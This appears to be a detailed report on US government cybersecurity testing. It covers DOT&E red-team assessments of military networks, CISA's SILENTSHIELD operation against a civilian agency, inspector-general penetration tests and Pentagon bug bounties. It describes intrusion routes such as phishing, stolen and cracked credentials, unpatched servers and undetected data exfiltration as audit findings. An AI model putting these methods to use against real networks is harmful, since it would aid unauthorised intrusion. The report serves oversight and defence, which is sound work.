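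The DCAPES case shows that a service can approve a system for full deployment after an operational test that provided no adequate evidence about its cybersecurity. It does not show that DCAPES is insecure, and later testing may have filled some of the gaps. DOT&E did not explain why the test agency departed from the plan. The staff cuts at DOT&E were not the cause, because both the test and the approval came before them.

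As of fiscal 2025, DOT&E also had too little data to evaluate whether the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a group of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations, could carry out its mission under cyberattack. DOT&E recommended, as it had in the two previous years, that the command speed up its work on requirements for the architecture as a whole. It also said that adequate testing would require a regular schedule and investment in places to test.

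### A smaller oversight office

DOT&E's own counts of the systems on its oversight list are somewhat higher than POGO's, but they also fell, from 265 in September 2024 to 173 a year later. Part of the drop came from combining entries.

The May 2025 cuts left DOT&E with 30 civilian positions, down from 126, of which 106 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Staff who follow individual programs told GAO that the loss of expertise made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and GAO did not report a case of either. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to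 oversee middle-tier programs.

A stop-work order on a support contract also disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months, and the office lost some of the secure workspace its staff need to handle classified information. Cybersecurity may have suffered less than other subjects. The reorganized office has new units for cyber and space, which it staffed faster than most of its other units, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

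## Red-team results on live military networks

Between fiscal 2014 and 2023, red teams attacking live US military networks found it increasingly hard to get in, but those that did could usually achieve their aims. The evidence comes from DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program. Its assessments cover a working headquarters with its ordinary staff, old equipment and connections to other commands, whereas a test of a new weapon covers one system.

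In 2011, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave combatant commands three years to assess their critical missions under realistic cyberattack. Budget cuts then disrupted the exercises used for these assessments. DOT&E reported that 8 of the 16 assessments planned for fiscal 2013 were to take place during exercises that commands cancelled, reduced or split into smaller events.

The program uses a "fusion cell" to connect the red team with the people who play the enemy's conventional forces, because breaking into a headquarters network does not by itself change the course of an exercise. If the commanders running the exercise allow it, a stolen plan can affect the mock battle. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E put the cost of a typical assessment at $400,000 to $800,000, compared with $8 million to $18 million for a large exercise.

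### Findings by year

The totals below come from DOT&E's annual chapters. For 2016, 2017 and 2023, they are counts of the entries in each chapter's activity list.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Main conclusion | Change in difficulty for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15 or 16 | At least one mission was at high risk in every exercise assessed | Some beginner and intermediate techniques worked less often |
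| 2015 | 13 | Red teams were often in a position to degrade missions | More low-skill attacks failed |
| 2016 | 12 | Critical missions were at risk from an advanced state | Some networks had begun to hold off limited-tier attackers |
| 2017 | 12 | Defenses were improving, but not enough to protect missions | Red teams had more difficulty getting in |
| 2018 | 54 | Missions remained at risk | Getting in or keeping access was harder in a growing number of cases |
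| 2019 | 44 | Critical missions were at high risk | No general change reported |
| 2020 | 33 | Critical missions were at high risk | No general change reported |
| 2021 | 45 | Defenses lagged behind adversaries' growing capabilities | Attacks were harder where trained defenders used zero trust (explained below) |
| 2022 | 49 | Defenses were still falling behind | Networks resisted low- and mid-level attackers better |
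| 2023 | 50 | Many missions remained vulnerable | Most outer defenses were effective, but attacks that got past them generally succeeded |

The jump from 12 to 54 in 2018 partly reflects a change in what DOT&E counted. Earlier lists mostly named exercises and visits to operational sites, while the 2018 list also included a phishing campaign, a tabletop exercise and eight events devoted to fixing problems. That year, 29 events examined effects on missions, compared with 11 to 15 a year from 2019 to 2023. The program assessed 12 exercises in 2014 and 10 a year in 2015 and 2016, so it was probably attacking only slightly more exercises in 2023 than in 2014. The COVID-19 pandemic caused the dip in 2020.

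The counts are also slightly inconsistent. For 2014, DOT&E reported 16 assessments in its summary and 15 in its account of activities. For 2019, it listed 38 events and six long-running operations, but put that year's total at 46 in the next year's chapter. These differences don't affect the main findings. More importantly, DOT&E didn't report in any of the chapters how many red teams got in, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

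### Routes into and across the networks

In fiscal 2014, red teams got in mainly through vulnerable web services and phishing (messages that trick people into giving an attacker access). They then spread through the network with stolen passwords and other credentials. DOT&E noted that one weak or default password could be enough, especially if it belonged to someone with administrator privileges. Assessors found many violations of the department's password rules, and DOT&E concluded that the rules were too difficult to implement, too hard to enforce, or both.

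A year later, DOT&E listed four weaknesses that testers consistently found both in new systems and in exercises:

- Exposed or poorly managed credentials.
- Misconfiguration, meaning that a system's settings did not meet the required standard.
- Missing patches for known vulnerabilities.
- Excessive trust, meaning services or connections that let an intruder in one system reach another.

Stolen credentials were especially useful because an intruder who logs in with a real password looks much like its owner. DOT&E found that red teams in the exercises of fiscal 2014 to 2017 preferred stolen credentials to software flaws, and administrative tools already on the network to their own tools, which defenders were more likely to notice. In fiscal 2019, according to DOT&E, red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks, gain greater privileges and take critical information "at will". Credentials,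 software configuration and the host network were the most common of the 11 types of vulnerability that DOT&E tracked that year.

Faster patching made some attacks harder, but DOT&E doubted that the department could ever patch everything. Attackers could exploit most new vulnerabilities within 30 days, and new ones appeared faster than the department could identify and fix them. DOT&E therefore recommended using realistic attacks to find which vulnerabilities threatened missions and dealing with those first.

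Excessive trust is harder to remove because commands need to share information. In one fiscal 2018 assessment, two red teams played the same adversary, and one team's access to a command's network allowed the other to attack a different command. In fiscal 2019, most networks shared with allies had no assigned cybersecurity provider and lacked the sensors that a provider would need to monitor them. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E found local organizations that depended entirely on defenses run at higher levels and did not know that those defenses had failed.

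In fiscal 2019, red teams showed that a physical intrusion into a building could give remote attackers access to equipment they could use later. In 2018, assessors examined systems that were several decades old and widely believed to be safe from modern attacks. They found that these systems had later received technology updates that were not in the original designs or security plans and might give an attacker a way in.

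### Effects on missions

DOT&E judged that red-team activity put at least one mission at high risk in every exercise assessed in fiscal 2014. The dangers were loss of sensitive information, manipulation of data and denial of service. A mission could be at high risk without failing. In Turbo Challenge, one of the assessed exercises, defenders kept the red team from affecting missions.

The judgments depended heavily on inference because commanders limited the damage that red teams could do. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E used the access a team had gained to estimate the likelihood and size of mission effects. In many cases, it concluded that the information within the team's reach could have enabled catastrophic physical attacks. This kind of inference is reasonable because an enemy who knows where a unit is going can prepare to strike it there. The inference is weaker for disruption, because access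 to a server may show that an attacker could have shut it down, but not whether the staff could have finished the mission by telephone.

In fiscal 2019, red teams helped the force playing the enemy use stolen information during exercises and showed how this could severely degrade missions. DOT&E saw very few cases of recovery after an attack, partly because exercises seldom allowed damage major enough to require it, and partly because recovery could take longer than the exercise.

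Some defensive responses could harm a mission. In fiscal 2014, defenders sometimes rebooted systems or reloaded software when they suspected an intrusion. Doing either at the wrong moment deprives users of a service they need, and reloading can remove patches and leave the system easier to attack.

The demonstrations the Chairman ordered in 2011 never became routine. By the end of fiscal 2014, DOT&E had not yet seen a command carry out a mission while facing an advanced cyber threat. Three years later, it had seen few demonstrations that a command could sustain its critical missions through a major attack. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E still had only limited data on whether forces could keep working under attack by an advanced adversary. The exercises therefore provide good evidence that attackers could reach important systems, but much less about how a command would perform after serious damage.

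### What longer operations found

The year-round work of the persistent cyber opposing force is the best evidence that short exercises miss serious flaws. In fiscal 2015, the force found an important vulnerability in networks supporting US Pacific Command and later confirmed that it was gone.

DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2016, long operations in the Pacific and elsewhere had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed. The public account doesn't include details of the flaws or their number. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E said a five-day exercise was barely long enough to confirm that forces were ready for their basic, non-cyber missions. A short assessment that finds no serious flaw is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

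The persistent teams could also respond to sudden changes. When the Defense Department introduced a telework system early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the teams found configuration problems that could have given an adversary access to commands' unclassified networks. They reported the problems to US Cyber Command, and the department's chief information officer issued guidance for fixing them.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021 described the persistent operations at six combatant commands and services as more "part-time" than persistent because there were too few planners and operators. DOT&E later reorganized the work around selected missions instead of geographic areas. It reported that in fiscal 2023, three red teams spent about six months on an operation supporting exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command. The teams chose specific targets using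 real intelligence about cyber threats.

### Whether the networks became harder to attack

The improvement was clearest against less capable attackers. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that some programs and networks had recently shown effective defenses against limited-tier attackers for the first time. Networks with current patches and correct settings could usually withstand such attacks. But teams imitating moderate-tier or weaker adversaries still routinely got into networks and worked there undetected for long periods.

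Red teams had more trouble getting in during fiscal 2017, yet almost every assessment and test still found exploitable problems. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E called the growing number of attacks that red teams found difficult "noteworthy and encouraging" but estimated that the improvements were "not outpacing the growing capabilities of potential adversaries". Red teams' difficulties are evidence about the defenses, but the public can't fully check the comparison with adversaries because much of the information about foreign states' capabilities is classified.

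Attacks became harder partly because defenses improved, but also because red teams were short of time and experienced members. DOT&E said that red teams in 2018 lacked time to prepare the range of attacks that the adversary they were imitating might use. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office alone took part in more than 200 events that year. It met its objectives in most cases but increasingly needed more time. DOT&E also reported that red teams were losing experienced members to private employers.

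Still, some later results are hard to explain by weaker attackers alone. In fiscal 2022, at least two combatant commands had strengthened their headquarters networks so much that red teams could not penetrate them, or could not move around when given access. The failure to move around is particularly informative because earlier teams had so often used stolen passwords to spread. In the same chapter, however, DOT&E said that red teams "routinely breach network perimeters". These statements can both be true if a few headquarters were much better defended than other parts of the military.

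The contrast was similar in fiscal 2023. DOT&E found effective outer defenses at most of the commands and services it assessed, and defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its objectives, but red teams that got inside generally succeeded. Defenses varied widely among the smaller organizations that supported the commands, and better-funded and better-trained defenders tended to do better.

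The successful defenses that DOT&E described in fiscal 2017 were in small networks, which typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams easily went unnoticed in very large networks, such as an Air Force network with about 800,000 users. At one defender for every 300 users, that network would need nearly 2,700 defenders. Good results at a small headquarters therefore may not apply to the larger networks it uses.

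The trend also provides little evidence about whether security improved on aircraft, ships or older weapons. As of fiscal 2016, most of the in-service equipment the program examined was command systems at headquarters, and the department had no established way to reexamine a system's security after fielding it.

### Repairs after an assessment

In fiscal 2014, the program added a "fix" phase, in which a separate team advised commands on how to correct the problems assessors had found. In fiscal 2018, senior leaders at one major command told the department's leadership that vulnerabilities might have weakened the command's ability to carry out its missions. The command fixed all the identified vulnerabilities within 60 days, and the assessors verified the repairs.

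Such quick repairs may not have been typical, but by fiscal 2020 the program had held 65 events devoted to fixing vulnerabilities. Three years later, DOT&E reported that commands almost always did better when they were reassessed. They may have improved partly because they knew what the assessors would look for, although verified repairs would also help against real attackers.

The Joint Regional Security Stacks were room-sized sets of equipment meant to centralize the defense of military networks. The Army and Air Force began installing them in 2016 without the independent cybersecurity assessments that major programs normally need. An assessment in September 2017 found important deficiencies in the technology, procedures and training. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E said the Defense Department had kept deploying the stacks on its unclassified network even though multiple assessments indicated that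 they did not help defend against realistic threats.

By contrast, the Defense Information Systems Agency shut down existing installations of a separate version for the department's secret-level network after another assessment found multiple cybersecurity problems. The department's chief information officer delayed further installations until fiscal 2023. DOT&E said the findings contributed to these decisions.

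### Zero trust

Zero trust security assumes that an intruder is already inside the network, whereas traditional security concentrates on keeping intruders out. A zero trust network repeatedly checks users' identities and the condition of their devices, and gives each user only the access needed for the job. It also encrypts data and is divided into small sections, so that a stolen password gives access to as little as possible.

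Zero trust addresses a weakness that DOT&E found when it analyzed exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020: defenders had particular difficulty detecting attackers who were moving through a network in search of a target. In fiscal 2020, a zero-trust design for Microsoft's Office 365 seemed able to provide significantly better security than the Defense Department's boundary defenses. After 15 assessments of the department's use of Office 365 the following year, DOT&E concluded that zero-trust principles improved data protection.

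The fiscal 2022 chapter described how far the department still had to go. Its observations included these:

- Multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password, still had gaps, as did the control of accounts with special privileges.
- Organizations still had trouble limiting users to the data they needed.
- Dividing the department's many networks into sections remained difficult.
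- Monitoring of devices had improved but was incomplete.
- Better visibility of what was happening on networks had helped defenders succeed.
- Some organizations had automated changes to their security settings, but many had not.

DOT&E reported again in fiscal 2023 that it had not yet seen a complete zero-trust system. By then the Defense Department was paying four commercial providers to develop and deploy such systems, and DOT&E had assessed one provider's version twice. DOT&E expected full adoption across the department to take several years and thought it might need more training, expertise and automation than planned.

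It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from zero trust itself. DOT&E's favorable result for fiscal 2021 came from networks with both zero-trust features and well-trained, active defenders. In fiscal 2022, it identified trained and capable defenders as the most critical factor in surviving an attack. Some of the well-defended networks it described in 2023 had also been through several rounds of assessment and improvement. A clearer test would compare similar defenders on networks with and without zero trust, but DOT&E's public chapters don't include one.

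### Attacks by radio

Zero trust would not stop every attack on military equipment, because some equipment can receive harmful data by radio. According to DOT&E, "relatively simple" radio-frequency cyberattacks caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal 2023. These attacks transmit data that disrupts the receiving system, unlike ordinary jamming, which drowns out a signal with noise.

DOT&E was also concerned about attacks on data buses, the internal connections that carry messages between the parts of an aircraft, ship or vehicle. Many data buses don't use the internet's standard protocols, so defenses built for office networks may not protect them. DOT&E had given a similar warning a year earlier, based on exercises, other program events and a few operational tests. DefenseScoop reported that both the US military and its adversaries were trying to get better at such attacks.

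The public results don't include which missions were disrupted or for how long. Some of the related work used simulated effects. DOT&E had two years of data on how missions could be affected by interference with aircraft transponders, which help forces tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Its teams developed ways to reproduce those effects safely in aircraft flying during exercises. These simulations are useful for studying how crews respond, but they don't show how easily an enemy could cause the same effects in combat. The finding that simple attacks caused critical disruptions is still serious because it suggests that at least some of these attacks didn't require the capabilities of an advanced state.

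### Activity since fiscal 2023

In fiscal 2023, DOT&E issued cyber assessments of Africa Command and the Navy. Its list of fiscal 2024 reports includes another assessment of the Navy and one of European Command. The European Command report is dated November 2023, only a month after the fiscal year began, so it probably covered work done in 2023. The reports are classified, and the public lists give only their titles and dates.

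For fiscal 2024, DOT&E planned its first assessment of an exercise called Apollo Griffen and a new wargame that would let leaders practice with damaged networks, which exercises often don't permit. The program had also begun preparing to test artificial intelligence, because it expected combatant commands to start using it. By the end of fiscal 2023, it had developed cyberattacks against AI systems and arranged a lasting test environment for them. It was also working with the department's AI office to obtain models still in development, so that red teams could practice attacking them.

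## Red-team and auditor tests of civilian agencies

Publicly reported tests of US civilian agencies have found many of the same weaknesses that red teams used on military networks, including old passwords, missing patches and alerts that nobody read. The most detailed account covers SILENTSHIELD, a CISA operation in which a red team took control of a large agency's network in 2023. CISA also publishes combined statistics from a larger number of simpler tests, and some inspectors general run simulated attacks on their own agencies.

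### SILENTSHIELD

In a SILENTSHIELD assessment, a CISA red team first imitates a capable foreign state for months without telling the agency's defenders, and then works with them on what it found. One purpose is to measure how long an intruder could go undetected in a network (the potential dwell time). The 2023 operation lasted about eight months, and the team worked with the defenders for the last three. The team began outside the agency as a remote user.

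The team found two ways in. One was a public web server with a known vulnerability that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The server was in a part of the network that ran Solaris, an operating system used mainly on servers. There the team found an old backup file containing a scrambled copy of a privileged account's password, which was weak enough to crack quickly. After capturing a second account's password, the team had unrestricted control of the Solaris network. It kept access to sensitive databases and web applications for months.

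The team promptly told its trusted agents inside the agency that the server lacked the patch, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. About two weeks after the team got in, code for exploiting the vulnerability appeared in a popular free toolkit. CISA also found that an unknown third party had exploited the vulnerability, though the advisory does not make clear whether this happened at the same agency. The agency had a more precise warning than most victims of a real attack get, although the trusted agents may have found it hard to press for a faster repair without revealing the test.

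The other way in was phishing. The team chose employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them triggered the malicious file. The team then found a list of usernames and passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts had broad administrative powers, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team used these accounts to take control of the agency's whole Windows domain, the computers and accounts that the agency managed together. It could reach some of the agency's most important servers, and those it accessed had no noticeable extra protection.

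The agency's network also had trusted connections to several other federal organizations. The team obtained a working password at one partner, but the account had too few privileges to get further into that partner's network. The account still helped the team find and crack an administrator's password at a second partner, where the team got into a machine. CISA said regular assessments and audits rarely test such routes, partly because different organizations own the networks. A partner could therefore do well in its own audit and still be open to an intruder who came through this agency.

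Two defenses slowed the team. The Solaris and Windows networks used different credentials, so control of the first did not give the team access to the second. After the team obtained Windows credentials through the phishing attack, it showed that an intruder could cross between the networks undetected. CISA thought a real adversary could probably have crossed without the phishing attack, by guessing passwords for longer or getting stolen ones elsewhere. The agency's identity management system, which controls how accounts are used, also blocked some common ways of reusing stolen credentials. The team got around it partly by using accounts the agency had never enrolled in the system.

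### What the agency's defenders noticed

According to CISA, the agency's network defenders never detected the team during the five-month attack phase. One afternoon, a bug caused one of the team's tools to send out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's monitoring tools did not classify it as unusual. After reaching its first objectives, the team used a wider range of methods, many of them less sophisticated, to attract attention.

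That did not work either. After five months, the agency's security operations center, the staff who detect and respond to intrusions, had not asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test. The team then told the center what it had been doing. Because the team chose when to end the attack phase, five months is a minimum estimate of how long a similar intruder could have stayed.

The agency's security software had detected and quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the file used in the phishing attack, but reading the alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. System administrators also spent weeks investigating strange behavior on the Solaris network but did not tell the security operations center. The red team could see what they were doing and reinstalled its tools elsewhere. Better software alone would not have fixed this, because the evidence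 the agency already had never reached the people responsible for acting on it.

CISA also reported that the defenders were used to catching the agency's internal red teams, which used particular methods. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of the agency's detection rules. Catching a familiar in-house team may therefore show mainly that defenders have learned its habits.

In the cooperative phase, the red team met the agency's staff every week but withheld the names of the files and machines it had used, so the defenders would have to find them. The defenders wrote a detection rule based on one of the team's tools. The rule found several similar tools but missed the six other kinds the team had installed. The investigation was harder because the agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days and had lost others to hardware failures. The defenders also did not monitor one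 type of internet traffic because they had assumed their parent organization was doing so. By the end, they responded faster to known techniques and had found activity they had previously missed.

The advisory's list of "noted strengths" consists of repairs that the agency made or planned after the attack. The agency eliminated more than 30 percent of its service accounts (accounts for software rather than people) and changed more than 85 percent of service-account passwords. It also rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch because their problems could not be fixed. These substantial repairs show how the agency responds to criticism, not how well it was defended in early 2023.

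SILENTSHIELD is strong evidence about one agency, which CISA did not name. It does not show how many others would have done as badly.

### CISA's yearly statistics

CISA's risk and vulnerability assessments cover many more organizations, in much less detail. Testers try to break into a network using known attack methods, then give its owner a list of recommended fixes. CISA did 37 of these assessments in fiscal 2020, according to Vumetric's *CISA Releases Analysis of 2020 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2021). The Record reported 121 for 2022.

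CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) reports on 143 assessments, including some by the Coast Guard. They covered state and local governments and private operators of critical infrastructure as well as federal civilian agencies, so the results are only rough evidence about federal agencies. The Record incorrectly described all 143 as tests of federal civilian agencies.

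A companion document, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), gives the total as 145 and breaks down how testers first got into a network. The last column below is calculated from CISA's percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers if testers recorded 327 successful entries.

| Way in | Share of successful entries | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts | 41.3% | 135 |
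| Phishing messages with a malicious link | 26.3% | 86 |
| Password cracking, flaws in public-facing applications, phishing attachments and other targeted phishing | 26.9% | 88 |
| Everything else | 5.5% | 18 |

"Valid accounts" covers real accounts that testers got into, for example because an organization had kept a default password or a former employee's account. CISA labels the percentages "success rates", but they add up to 100, so they must be each method's share of all successes, not how often it worked when testers tried it. Valid accounts worked in about 93 percent of the 145 assessments if testers counted each method at most once per assessment, but the proportion could be much lower if they counted every account they got into.

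The shares also depend on what the testers chose to try. CISA's teams look for the easiest way in that will not disrupt the organization's work, and a working password is often both easy and safe. The low share for software flaws is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare. In SILENTSHIELD, the team got in through one unpatched server.

Comparisons between years have the same problem. According to HIPAA Journal, more than half of successful attacks used valid accounts in 2022, compared with 41 percent in 2023. Organizations may have become better at protecting accounts, but the share could also have fallen because phishing succeeded more often or because CISA tested a different mix of organizations.

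A few of the published figures appear to be true success rates. The Record reported that, in what appear to be the fiscal 2022 results, organizations blocked 13 percent of targeted phishing attempts at the edge of the network and 78 percent of links or attachments on the user's device. If the 78 percent applies to messages that had passed the network edge, about one in five got through both defenses, and an attacker who can send dozens of messages needs only one to work.

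In fiscal 2023, the Coast Guard's testers cracked passwords to gain access to the most powerful administrator accounts in 89 percent of their assessments. They were testing ports and other maritime organizations run by companies or by state and local governments, so the rate does not apply directly to federal agencies.

### Passwords and data theft at the Interior Department

Inspectors general provide evidence about individual agencies, mostly about what an intruder could do after getting in. The Interior Department's inspector general has run some of the most informative tests.

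The Interior Department's inspector general reported in January 2023 that its testers had cracked 18,174 of the department's 85,944 active passwords, or 21 percent, including those of 288 accounts with elevated privileges. The testers worked from the scrambled copies of passwords that Interior's systems store, which the department gave them. A real attacker would have had to steal those copies first, which usually requires considerable access to a network. But the SILENTSHIELD team obtained such copies on both of the networks it attacked, so a capable intruder could realistically do the same.

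A year later, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General (OIG) report *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) described a test of whether the department would notice someone stealing personal data. The target was a cloud system holding sensitive information on tens of thousands of federal employees. To avoid disrupting work, the department gave the testers a copy of the system with the same security controls. They filled it with fake personal records and, working from a machine inside the system, tried to send them out. Their account had no special privileges, and they installed no extra tools.

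Over a week, the testers ran more than 100 tests and took out more than a gigabyte of data, containing over 30 million fake records. The department's data loss prevention software blocked none of the tests, and its security analysts recognized none as malicious. The testers designed their last attempt to trigger a response, using none of the usual methods for avoiding notice, but it also succeeded. The department could have ended the exercise at any time by cutting off the testers' machine.

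The Interior Department's OIG found that the department had never carried out the required regular tests of these controls, even though the system had been in the cloud for years and the department classed it as a high-value asset. One defense did work well. The testers tried dozens of times to connect from the system to websites known to control malicious software, and either the department or a shared federal internet gateway blocked every attempt. Interior could therefore stop traffic to addresses already known to be dangerous, but could not recognize sensitive data leaving for an unfamiliar one. CISA criticized the agency in SILENTSHIELD for a similar reliance on known signs of attack.

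The test covered only one of the department's more than 100 cloud systems, and the testers started inside it, so they did not test its outer defenses. Still, the result is hard to dismiss for that system, because the testers used well-known techniques and were not caught in over 100 attempts.

In an earlier test at Interior, testers attacked the department's Wi-Fi from outside its buildings' networks, and neither its IT staff nor its guards noticed them. The inspector general said Russian intelligence agents had previously used many of the same attacks, according to The Hill's *Interior Department watchdog ‘highly successful’ at hacking agency’s networks*.

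### Tests at Commerce and other agencies

The Commerce Department's inspector general got similar results when testing the office that directly supports the Secretary of Commerce. In March 2022, testers used laptops supplied by the office to carry out more than 70 malicious actions over six days, including running sample malware and sending out more than 100,000 fake personal records. The office's security operations center missed over 98 percent of these actions, according to Commerce Department OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023).

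Poor configuration explains much of this result. A contractor had set part of the office's laptop security software to record suspicious activity without blocking most of it, and the software stopped only one of the roughly 70 actions. The software also still had its default password, which was the first result of a web search. Anyone who looked it up could have turned off the protection. The office took 24 days to change the password after the inspector general warned it.

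A separate security center serving the whole department discovered one of the tests by coincidence while updating a monitoring tool. It alerted the Secretary's office two days after the testing ended. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the two centers then communicated slowly, which lengthened the response. The department agreed with all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

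The same inspector general reported that a red team had gained undetected access to an administrator account at the Commerce Department's Census Bureau. The bureau objected that it had knowingly let the testers in, according to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes Inspector General claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*. If so, the test is poor evidence about the bureau's outer defenses. The objection matters less for what the testers did once inside, because letting them into the network would not by itself give them control of an administrator's account.

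The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, also "did not effectively detect and respond" to a simulated attack, according to FEDweek's *Another Simulated Attack Finds Weakness in Agency Cyber Defenses*. The bureau oversees export controls, which makes it an attractive target for foreign states.

Results elsewhere have been more mixed. Testers of a federal health office's cloud systems found 25 components with flaws that the office had not adequately fixed in time, and 13 systems missing from its inventory. But when employees clicked on the testers' phishing links, security controls blocked access to their accounts, SC Media reported. At the Peace Corps, testers penetrated four critical systems and found problems ranging from minor to critical, including exposed sensitive files, according to MeriTalk.

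These tests can't provide a government-wide failure rate, because inspectors general choose which systems to attack and have good reason to choose important ones or ones they already suspect are weak. Counting attempts can also overstate the evidence. A single missing capability could explain all 100 of Interior's failures to detect data theft, so they shouldn't be counted as 100 independent failures.

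Inspectors general have continued to run such tests, but the public often learns little from them. The Agriculture Department's inspector general tested employees' passwords but withheld the results in USDA OIG's *USDA’s Management of Password Security* (2025). In June 2026, the National Archives' inspector general alerted managers to weaknesses connected with internal penetration testing. The public version, NARA OIG's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified During the Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 FISMA Audit* (2026), is a short notice that does not describe them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's inspector general emulated attacks for an August 2026 audit, FDIC OIG's *The FDIC’s Incident Detection and Response Program* (2026), and released a redacted version.

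### CISA's red teams since the 2025 cuts

In early 2025, CISA ended at least two contracts that supplied red-team workers. Christopher Chenoweth, a penetration tester on one of them, wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had cut his entire red team and its support staff. He said the cut affected more than 100 people and that a second team was cut the following week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*.

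CISA denied having "laid off" its red team. It said it had ended contracts to remove duplicated work, that no CISA employee had lost a job as a result, and that its red teams were continuing "without interruption". Both accounts of the staffing can be true, because Chenoweth was describing contractors and CISA was describing its own employees. But losing that many people probably reduced how much of this work CISA could do, unless much of it really was duplicated.

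CISA's workforce also shrank. About 774 employees accepted buyouts or early retirement in 2025, and another round of layoffs followed in October (Axios, *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency*, 2025). In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to study the cuts because they thought Congress knew too little about them (Geller, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*, 2026).

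By September 2026, CISA was rebuilding. It had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, said operational teams and regional staff had priority (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In October, the agency published a strategy that included a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). There appears to be no public figure for how many red-team members CISA has now or how many of the prospective hires will join them.

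CISA has published at least one new red-team report since the cuts, an advisory released on August 25, 2026. It covers simultaneous tests of two unnamed organizations that had asked for them, a government organization and a water utility, which a later section discusses. At the government organization, the team got in by phishing, gained control of the domain and reached sensitive business systems undetected. Security staff received alerts but did not act on them, and thousands of false alarms helped to hide the real ones, according to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026).

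The result closely resembles SILENTSHIELD's, but the organization may not be a federal agency. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) places it in the "government services and facilities" sector, which also includes state and local bodies. SILENTSHIELD therefore appears to be CISA's most recent detailed public account of a red-team attack on an organization it identified as a federal civilian agency.

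The new advisory is also limited evidence of CISA's current capacity. CISA published its SILENTSHIELD findings the year after the operation, so a 2026 report could describe work by people who have since left.

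## Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure at the Defense Department

Outside researchers have sent almost 60,000 reports of possible flaws to the Defense Department's vulnerability disclosure program since 2016. Such a program lets anyone report a flaw at any time, usually without pay, and promises not to prosecute people who follow its rules. A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid flaws they find in specified systems, usually within a set time.

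Researchers in bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure programs look for flaws on permitted targets and normally stop once they can prove that a flaw exists, whereas a red team in an adversarial assessment tries to reach an objective before anyone stops it. In April 2026, for example, one researcher found an unprotected interface that exposed usernames and scrambled passwords, including those of administrators, according to *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). The SILENTSHIELD team used a similar find while taking control of a network. A disclosure program records the exposed passwords as one flaw, but it does not show how far an intruder could have gotten with them or whether the defenders would have noticed.

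### Hack the Pentagon

The federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, opened on April 18, 2016 and ran for 24 days. It covered five public websites. The Defense Digital Service, a small technology office in the Pentagon, ran it with the company HackerOne. The main results, from a Department of Defense fact sheet, Claims Journal (2016) and HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* page, were:

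- 1,410 people registered, and about 250 of them submitted at least one report.
- The first report arrived after 13 minutes, and nearly 200 had arrived within six hours.
- Of 1,189 reports, 138 described valid and unique flaws.
- The contest cost $150,000, of which about $75,000 went to the researchers. One of them earned $15,000.

Only 12 percent of the reports counted as valid and unique. Reviewers counted each flaw once, and 250 people searching the same five sites must often have found the same ones, so some of the other reports described real flaws. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, but it may not have been valid, and more than a thousand people could start at once, so that time is a poor guide to how long one attacker would need.

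The department fixed all 138 flaws within little more than a month of the contest's end, according to Defense Secretary Ash Carter's account in the Belfer Center's *Pentagon's first bug bounty exceeded all expectations*. The U.S. Digital Service, the government's technology office, estimated in its report to Congress, *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost $1 million. The office had a stake in the comparison because the Defense Digital Service was one of its teams. Still, about $1,100 per flaw is cheap. A bounty pays only for the flaws people happen to find, while an auditor can be required to check everything on a list.

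### Later bounties

The military services and several civilian agencies held their own contests. By November 2017, researchers had found thousands of valid flaws and earned more than $300,000, according to SecureWorld (2017). More than 100 of the flaws were of high or critical severity. The thousands of flaws probably include many that were reported without pay through the disclosure program, because $300,000 would have paid for fewer than 600 flaws at the first contest's average of about $540 each.

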